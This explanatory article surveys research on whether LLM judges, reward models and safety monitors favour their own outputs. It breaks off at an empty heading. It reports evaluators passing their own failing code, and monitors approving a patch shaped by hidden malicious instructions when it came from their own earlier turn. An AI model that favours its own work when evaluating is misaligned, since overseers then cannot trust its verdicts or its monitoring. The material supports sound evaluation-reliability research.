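# Do judge and monitor models acquire preferences about what they evaluate?

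## What judges, reward models and monitors do, and what would count as a preference

Developers first used large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, to write answers and code. They now also use them to evaluate what other models write and do. An evaluating model may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or stop an agent (a model that acts on a computer through tools) from running a harmful command. These verdicts determine which model ranks first on a benchmark, which behaviour training strengthens and which actions go ahead.

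All of this assumes that the verdict depends on the thing being evaluated. Researchers have repeatedly found verdicts that depend on other things as well, such as the order of two answers or the length of one. Some of these dependencies look like measurement errors. Others look more like a preference for the evaluator's own text, models from the same developer, certain values, particular consequences of the verdict, or staying in its position. The difference matters because a developer can often correct for a fixed error once its size is known, while a system with a preference might reach the result it favours in another way.

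### Judges, reward models and monitors

A judge is a language model asked, in an ordinary prompt, to score or compare outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In one case from the paper, a user asks for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One assistant gives three slight variations on "increasing the money supply", while the other discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, an OpenAI model acting as judge, explains that the first answer is repetitive and chooses the second.

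Besides comparing a pair of answers, a judge can grade one answer alone or against a reference solution. It can also fill in a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a rubric with scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge gave its verdict in a separate field, and the verdict did not have to match the scores. Judges are used mostly for benchmarking, where open-ended questions have no answer key and human graders are slow. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

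A reward model gives a number to an answer. It is typically a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a single score, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe it. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one, and adjust the scores r until they predict those labels. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

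P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If one answer scores 3 and another scores 2, the chance that the first is preferred is about 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Reward models are used in training. A second model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. A consistent bias in the scores can therefore carry over into the second model's behaviour.

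A monitor reads another system's actions, or its own, and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Monitors are used mainly in deployment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete some of them. Before the command runs, a monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block it. If the decision is to block, the command is checked a second time, with written reasoning. The monitor should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

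This arrangement is now routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the monitor caught 89%. The monitor does worse on subtler cases. It let through 17% of 52 real overreaching actions that Anthropic had collected from its staff's sessions.

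One model can hold several of these roles. A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward in training, and a coding agent may review a change it wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a patch and then rate its security risk or decide whether to approve it.

### Where the question began

Zheng and colleagues named three biases of judges in 2023. A judge shows position bias when it favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, and verbosity bias when it favours longer answers. It shows "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology, when it favours answers it generated itself.

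Position bias was the easiest to demonstrate. Swapping the order of two similar answers left GPT-4's verdict unchanged in 65% of cases, but that of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. This bias has since almost disappeared from general-purpose judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that in five judges from 2026, a swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those expected by chance, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

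The evidence for self-enhancement was much weaker. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates each judge gave with those people gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not determine whether the bias existed. They explained that a controlled test is hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The name remained in use, although it suggests a motive that the data had not shown. Later papers went further and called the bias "narcissism", an interpretation that Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

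### Preference as a disposition to choose

In everyday speech a preference involves feeling, and nobody knows how to check a judge for that. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use a narrower definition, "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks", and take no position on whether models experience anything. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start on the one it picked, so that the choice had a consequence. Merely asking a model what it would like yields stated preferences, which can differ from what it does. The models chose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as sorting words, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. Wang and colleagues converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a term to account for any tendency to pick the option in a given position.

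Those are preferences about work, and they do not show that a model has preferences about verdicts. By the same definition, an evaluator has a preference if it has a stable disposition to give verdicts that favour a particular party, value or result beyond what the merits support. A bias is any systematic departure of verdicts from the merits. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams heavy has a bias but no preference. A preference that affects verdicts will show up as a bias, but a bias can arise in many other ways.

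### Where a preference could come from

The earliest possible source is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models from one developer that were built on different language models. Both scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The preference data cannot account for the difference, since both were trained on the same data. In experiments with reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, reducing the gap between the two bases took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

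Preferences may also come from later training. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to choose questions where a good answer could help a lot and to avoid questions where an answer could do harm, which is roughly what developers reward. Other choices are harder to trace, such as the aversion to tedious work, which was stronger in more capable models even though developers want models to do such work. Wang and colleagues think many such preferences were not trained on purpose, but they had no purely pretrained models to compare against, so they could not tell at which stage the preferences arose.

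A tendency can also arise from what the model reads during the task. Khullar and colleagues found that monitors tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when a user presented the same action. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by malicious instructions hidden in the code. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that the preferences a model displays also depend on the persona it is playing.

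How to remove a tendency depends on where it came from. Starting a new conversation may remove one that the context created, but it won't affect one that came from the base model.

### Five checks

Experimenters must infer a model's dispositions from its verdicts. Five checks help determine whether a pattern in those verdicts supports a claim about preference.

1. The verdict moves in one direction while the content stays fixed. The experimenter changes only the framing, for example the name attached to an answer, and measures the verdict shift, the resulting change in verdicts. Part of any change is chance, since many judges do not repeat themselves exactly. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts under the new framing and 10 of 100 on a plain repetition, the excess is 16. The excess must also lean one way, because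 changes that cancel out favour nobody.

2. Answer quality and the judge's uncertainty do not explain the move. A strong model that usually writes the better answer ought to choose its own answer usually. Uncertainty is the less obvious problem. On a question that the judge itself got wrong, it may be unable to tell which answer is right and may vote for its own more or less at random. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by swapping in another model's equally wrong answer and checking how often the judge voted for that one. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

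3. The move is aimed at an identity or an outcome, and not at surface features. Soumik gave judges the same content with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) and as plain prose. Four of five judges strongly favoured the markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. If such a judge also writes in markdown, its taste in formatting will look just like favour towards itself. To pass this check, the lean has to follow the author, or the consequence of the verdict, when the style is held constant.

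4. The tendency is stable across runs and wordings. A lean that appears under one phrasing of the prompt and vanishes under a paraphrase belongs to the phrasing. Stability need not mean one fixed ranking, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of several rankings often predicts a model's choices better.

5. The tendency persists against instructions or at a cost. If the sentence "ignore who wrote this" removes a lean, the lean was a default that the model drops on request. A cost tests the same thing from the other side, for instance when the favoured verdict commits the model to more work or lowers a score it has been told to maximise. The instruction has to be one that the model is able to follow, or disobedience tells us nothing.

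A verdict that passes the first check can be called biased, provided the change in framing should not have mattered. Calling something a preference requires passing all five checks, and a single experiment seldom includes them all. Much of the evidence therefore supports a claim between the two, such as that a judge really does favour its own answers, though the cause is still unknown.

### A bias that is not a preference: long answers

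Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The judges returned a tie when given two identical answers. The two weaker judges usually favoured the longer answer although it contained no new information, so their tendency to favour length passes the first check.

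It probably fails the second. The padding did not improve the answers, but mistaking length for quality could explain the verdicts, because longer answers are often more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer version was better, each of the five judges picked the longer version 88 to 100% of the time. A judge that treats length as a sign of completeness would get these cases right but would also favor padded answers.

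The case for a preference breaks down at the third check, because the padding moves the verdict, whoever wrote the answer and whatever follows from the result. There is also no general pull towards length for a preference to explain. On padded pairs, Soumik measured +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, where a negative score means the judge favoured the shorter answer. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges marked it down, with padding lowering the better answer's share of verdicts by a median of 12 percentage points. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no effect of length in 21 judges, but warns that one rubric and one measure of length may not generalise. These studies mostly compare one judge with another, so the fourth check, stability across wordings,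 remains open for any single judge.

The fifth check, persistence against an instruction, could mislead because a judge that cannot tell length apart from thoroughness will produce the same verdicts as one that can but disregards the instruction. The prompt that Lukassen and colleagues used tells every judge to ignore length, yet padding still shifted the verdicts, which either kind of judge could explain. Inability would be a less likely explanation if a judge favoured long answers only when the longer one came from its own developer's model, and went back to ignoring length when the names were removed.

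## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

The usual test for self-preference gives a judge two anonymous answers to the same question, one of them its own. The simplest measure is how often the judge picks its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for eleven models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. It saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the eleven, picked its own answer in 55% of the maths comparisons and 52% of the knowledge ones.

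Those rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often Qwen's answer was actually better. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of problems, its opponent solves 40%, and their successes are independent. Out of 100 problems, the stronger model alone is right on 54, the weaker one alone is right on 4, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 42. A perfect judge would vote for the stronger model 54 times and for the weaker one 4 times. If the stronger model is that judge, it votes for itself more than 13 times as often as for its opponent, even though it has no bias.

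Chen and colleagues found that the better a model did on a task, the more often it voted for itself, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 for the three kinds of task. The better models were also more accurate judges. Ranking judges by their raw rate of self-votes therefore largely ranks them by ability.

### Comparing the votes with an oracle label

Researchers can use an oracle label, an independent verdict on which answer is better, to separate the votes a judge's own answer deserved from those it did not. The label can come from an answer key for maths and knowledge questions, and from running tests for code. Chen and colleagues used both answer keys and tests, and kept only the problems where exactly one of the two answers was right.

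They first measured what share of a judge's votes for itself were deserved. The share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for a 70B Llama model on the maths problems, and between 81% and 89% on the other two tasks. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a judge that always votes for itself without reading the answers would also get a high share if it is good at the task. In the example above, such a judge would vote for itself on all 58 problems with a single right answer, and 54 of those votes, or 93%, would be deserved.

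When its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for itself 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to vote for it, especially on these two tasks.

Roytburg and colleagues combine both kinds of vote in one formula:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

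Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better according to the oracle label. LSP ("legitimate self-preference") is the average probability that the judge votes for itself in those comparisons, and ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") is the same probability in the comparisons it should lose. So, over all comparisons, (1 − Acc) × ILSP is the rate at which the judge wrongly votes for itself, and Acc × (1 − LSP) is the rate at which it wrongly votes for its opponent. The formula follows from defining bias as the overall rate at which the judge votes for itself minus the rate at which it should. This is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc, which rearranges to the expression above.

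Take a judge with Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.35, and give it 100 comparisons. It wrote the better answer in 60 of them. It votes for itself in 54 of those and gives away 6. It ought to lose the other 40 but votes for itself in 14. In total it votes for itself 68 times where 60 would be right:

Bias = 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08

Because the formula gives a net figure, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If ILSP in this example were 0.15, the bias would be zero, although the judge would still award itself six undeserved wins. Random guessing can also produce a nonzero bias without any preference. A judge that guesses at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc, which is 0.40 for a weak model that deserves to win 10% of its comparisons and −0.40 for a strong model that deserves to win 90%.

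### Gold judgments for questions without an answer key

Judges mostly grade answers to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface*, by a separate group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the key with a "gold judgment", the combined verdict of three models from outside the families it tests (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. This is the bias in the formula above, with the gold win rate in place of Acc.

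One of their comparisons shows what the correction does. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 50.0%, so Qwen appeared to favour itself slightly. But Qwen's win rate under the gold judgment was 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

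Small models had by far the largest DBG scores. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges. The 86% that the other Chen group measured for Qwen2.5-72B does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers only comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose, while the DBG score is a net figure over all comparisons. A DBG score of 41.7 is also close to what a judge would get by choosing at random if its own answers deserved to win 8% of the time.

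The gold judgment is uncertain. When human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with it on 74. The overall win rates were closer, at 63% according to the annotators and 66% according to the gold judgment, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. When the gold judgment wrongly marks a judge's own answer as worse, the judge's correct vote for that answer counts as bias.

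The DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. In the model that Chen and colleagues use to justify the measure, a judge's score for its own answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each vote. Suppose the bias is 0.5. If the two answers are equally good, the judge's chance of voting for itself rises from 50% to 62%. If its own answer is three points better, the chance rises only from 95% to 97%. The same bias adds 12 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, so DBG scores are hard to compare between pairs of models with different gaps in quality.

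### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer

Both Chen groups treat a judge's undeserved vote for its own answer as a sign of bias, but the judge may just have been unsure. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who cannot solve a problem and is then given it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may choose the wrong option without being attached to it.

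The swap they use to control for this has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer according to the oracle label.
2. Find another model whose answer to that question also lost to the reference.
3. Show the judge that model's answer next to the reference, and record the probability that it votes for the losing answer.
4. Subtract this from the probability that it votes for its own losing answer.

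If several models qualify as stand-ins, the probability in step 3 is the average across them. The difference, averaged over all questions, is the excess that might be due to the answer being the judge's own. In the worked example, the judge voted for 35% of its own losing answers. If it also votes for 30% of the stand-ins' answers, the excess is 5 points, and poor judgement can explain all but 2 of its 14 undeserved votes.

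Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four studies, including those by both Chen groups. The table below shows some of the results with the control. The middle column is calculated by subtraction, using the two figures they report.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answers | Votes for other models' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
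| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

For Llama 4 Scout, the apparent self-preference falls from 35.3% to 6.5%. Scout still voted for its own wrong answers in about a third of cases, but it voted for other models' wrong answers almost as often. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure falls from 43.5% to 22.9%, so about half of the effect remains, and this is one of the clearest cases of self-preference in the paper.

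A negative excess means the judge was more likely to vote for another model's losing answer than for its own. This doesn't show a bias against its own answers, because a stand-in only has to be worse than the reference and could still be better than the judge's answer. For GPT-4, the stand-ins came from strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and there were only 59 losing summaries to compare.

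The control also changes which models look biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had looked biased with a DBG score of 41.7, voted for losing answers half the time, whoever had written them. Qwen2.5-14B, which had looked nearly unbiased with a score of 2.1, had an excess of 9.2 points, and Qwen2.5-32B had one of 11.9. On the knowledge questions, the excess in the Qwen2.5 series rose from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. So a link between size and self-preference remains under the control, although large models make few mistakes to test it on. For Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems, where the earlier count was 86%, Roytburg and colleagues found an average vote probability of 54.1% for its own losing answers and an excess of 20 points, an estimate based on 20 losing answers.

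### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues describe their 89.6% figure in the body of the paper as the average share due to evaluator uncertainty, but in the abstract as the portion of self-preference covered by the results that remain statistically significant.

The results table supports the description in the body. It lists the relative drop for each combination of judge and task, such as 81.6% for Scout's fall from 35.3 to 6.5. The plain average of these drops is 89.6% over the 50 combinations without news summaries. It would be 93.5% with the four news-summary combinations included.

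This average is harder to interpret than the absolute numbers, because it counts a negative excess as a drop of more than 100% and gives a combination with 20 losing answers the same weight as one with 2,000. Across the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time and for other models' losing answers about 34% of the time. The excess was significantly above zero in 28 of all 54 combinations, and zero or negative in 21. The typical judge in this set had a small excess, while a minority, mostly larger models, had a substantial one.

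The control depends on the stand-ins being about as good as the judge, which Roytburg and colleagues checked in several ways. Judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates against the reference models, with a correlation of 0.85. The results were in the same direction, with wider margins of error, when they kept only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, or only the two models closest to it in overall accuracy. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own model family made little difference.

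They also measured a judge's uncertainty by how evenly its votes were split between the two options. Judges that were unsure about their own losing answers were about equally unsure about the stand-ins. This is consistent with hard questions, rather than the judge's authorship, causing most of the undeserved votes.

On open-ended tasks, the oracle labels still come from language models, with the same risk of error as the gold judgment. The excess also doesn't show why the judge favours its own answers, which could be because of their style as easily as anything to do with authorship.

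### Grading against yes-or-no criteria

A judge has less discretion when it works through a checklist than when it compares two answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether self-preference persists when judges only have to say whether an answer meets a specific criterion. They used twelve models as both writers and judges, and began with criteria that a program can check. In IFEval, a test of following instructions, a criterion might be that the answer contains no commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, each criterion is one hidden test that the code must pass.

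They measure how often a judge marks a criterion as met when its own answer fails it, and divide this rate by the judge's average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient towards itself than towards unrelated models.

On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the highest, at 20.15. Its code failed 337 tests, and as a judge it marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. It made this mistake 1.9% of the time for unrelated models. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. GPT-5 wrongly passed seven of its own 32 failures there, giving a ratio of 1.47, which was within the margin of error of 1.

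The ratio makes judges that are lenient with everyone look less biased. Llama 4 Maverick marked 78% of its own failed tests as passed, compared with 58% of unrelated models' failed tests, which gives a ratio of 1.34. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 20% and 3%, which gives 5.97. But Maverick's gap is larger in percentage points, at about 20 compared with 17. GPT-5 stands out on either measure, with a gap of 36 points.

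This comparison does not account for how hard the failures are to spot. GPT-5 was the best at programming in the group, so its failures are likely to be subtle, whereas weaker models often produce code that is plainly broken. A judge would then miss more of GPT-5's failures even if it did not favour its own answers. When Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty in further analyses, GPT-5's ratio generally fell but mostly stayed well above 1.

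They also tested subjective criteria using HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and tens of thousands of criteria written by people. They used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than the reference did on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Differences this large can change which model leads a benchmark. The two Llama judges were less likely to overlook their own failures than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. But without an independent answer key, a judge that is right where the five others are wrong also appears biased.

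### Asking several judges to rank the same answer

Another way to deal with quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models each answered every question, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers from best to worst. The measure is

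D = (average place from the other seven judges) − (place from the model that wrote the answer)

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is 5 − 3 = 2. Writing well does not raise a model's D, because all the judges rank the same text.

All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did. The difference averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven across all judges and questions, but it varied widely between judges. The places in this table follow from the win rates and differences that Ansari and colleagues report.

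| Judge | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
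| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The raw self-preference rate would have been badly misleading here. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost every rival's, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

However, the difference is limited by how highly the other judges already rank the model. They put Opus second on average, so it could gain at most one place by ranking itself higher, and it gained 0.97. This does not show that Opus favours itself less than GPT-5.6 Sol does, because Sol had room to move up by nearly four places.

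Evaluator uncertainty could explain some of these results, but not the largest ones. A judge that ranks carelessly will place answers closer to the middle of the list, 4.5, which raises answers that others put near the bottom. If Qwen 3.8 27B ranked at random about one time in eight, its own answers would rise from 7.0 to 6.7 even if it didn't favour itself. Random ranking could have raised Sol's answers by only about 0.2 places, because they were already near the middle, and it would have lowered Terra's.

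The measure is also slightly inflated because the other judges favour their own answers too. When one of them moves its own answer up, the other seven answers move down a little. If all eight judges raised their own answers by the same amount, a true rise of about 1.07 places would produce the observed 1.22.

A more serious problem is that Ansari and colleagues have no verdict from doctors. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good, then judges answers by the same standards. If Sol values a kind of evidence that the other models undervalue, its answers will contain that evidence and it will rank them highly, and it might be right to do so. Comparing judges controls for quality they agree on, but not for their disagreements about what makes an answer good. Removing the five scoring criteria from the prompt made no real difference; the average was 1.26 places on 100 of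 the questions. This rules out the wording of those criteria as the cause, but the judges' own standards could still be responsible.

The result also depends on whether judges score or rank the answers. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Terra is probably strict with all answers, and a raw score reflects both a judge's strictness and its favouritism. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

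Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 simulated consultations, each with one of the models as the doctor and a separate model as the patient. The average difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. Each model wrote only one answer or conversation per case, and each judge ranked it once under each condition, so the study does not show how much the results would vary on a second run.

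### Equally good answers, and answers without prose

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. On such pairs, a judge that is unsure should choose its own answer half the time, so its guesses cannot be mistaken for self-preference. To remove general tastes in style, they also subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. They excluded judges that could not tell clearly good answers from clearly bad ones.

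Several strong models still favoured their own answers. Yang and colleagues call them "Machiavellian Judges", a name with the same problem as "narcissism". The matching is the weak point, because the two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. When three experts sorted 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, their groups matched the automatic labels of equal and unequal for about 80% of pairs. Some pairs labelled equal therefore contained a better answer, and a judge may have picked its own answer because it was better.

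The strongest evidence against a general self-preference comes from an experiment in which the judges had no model-written text to read. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 that would work best together. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Every model chose from the same sentences, so the selections could not contain its writing style. They were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

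Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, the gap was 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. They also left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With these adjustments, judges scored their own selections 0.003 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.05 points.

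That is an average over judges, and Chae and colleagues found that individual judges varied considerably around it. Some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. Besides lacking prose, the task differs from the medical one in two ways. A selection of story elements contains no factual errors, so a judge cannot overlook its own mistakes in it. The judges also scored one selection at a time instead of ranking it against others, and Pombal and colleagues had found that self-preference was strongest when a judge compared its own answer directly with another model's.

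## Finding out what the judge reacts to: its style, its taste or the label "yours"

Some judges still favour their own answers after researchers account for quality and uncertainty, by around 20 percentage points in the clearest cases. The answers in those tests were anonymous, so something in the text must have led the judges to favour their own. A judge may have recognised its own writing. Or it may have favoured predictable wording, a certain style, or content that met its standards, in which case it would have favoured the same text from any other author. Outside blind tests, the prompt can also tell the judge that it wrote an answer.

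In an ordinary blind comparison, every explanation in which the judge reacts to the text itself predicts the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one possible cause and keep the others fixed.

| Explanation | What raises the rating | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The judge can tell that it wrote the answer | Change how well the judge recognises its own writing, and keep the answers the same |
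| Familiarity | The judge finds the wording predictable | Compare its own answers with other models' answers that it finds equally predictable |
| Style | The answer has a length, layout or tone that the judge favours | Rewrite both answers in one style |
| Taste | The answer does what the judge considers good | Let models choose content without writing anything, then have them score the choices blind |
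| Label | The prompt attributes the answer to the judge | Put the same label on answers the judge did and did not produce |

Real experiments rarely separate these factors this cleanly. Rewriting an answer, for example, changes its style but also makes it less predictable to the model that wrote it and harder for that model to recognise.

### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They used "self" to mean only the model that generated the text, without assuming that a model has any concept of itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries next to one from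 another source and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which was better. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a score of 0.5 meant no recognition or no preference.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy when it had another summary to compare them with. When it saw one summary at a time, it rarely identified any as its own, including those it had written. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from those written by people, but not from those of the two GPT models.

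All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. For any pair, the two models' preference scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If both had applied the same standard, the sum would have been exactly 1. So the two models must have disagreed about some summaries, with each leaning towards its own.

To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on summaries of 500 articles to identify which summary they had written. Both models then exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Training on one of the two news datasets had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

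Fine-tuning might have changed the models in some other way, so the researchers also trained copies on unrelated tasks. Some copies learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The results for these copies fell on the same line.

The result is suggestive, but it could have other causes. The fine-tuned models had learned to answer a question about two summaries with the number of their own summary, and the question about quality used the same format, so they may have simply repeated the trained answer. A copy trained to pick the longer summary does not test for this. The copy that always answers "1" is also weak evidence, because averaging over both orders of the summaries gives it 0.5 on both scales, whatever it recognises or prefers.

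The influence could also run the other way, with a model claiming a summary as its own because it looks good. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2's confidence that an XSUM summary was its own closely followed its confidence that the summary was better, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Yet it could not tell its own summaries from those of the GPT models. This is what we would expect if it answered both questions by judging quality. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out a related possibility, that fine-tuned models wrote better summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning. But this does not show whether a model judges authorship or quality first.

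Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial, and suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it. They also point out that controlling for a text feature is difficult because the model may use that feature to recognise its answers. If it recognises them by their length, removing differences in length removes recognition too.

### Familiar wording

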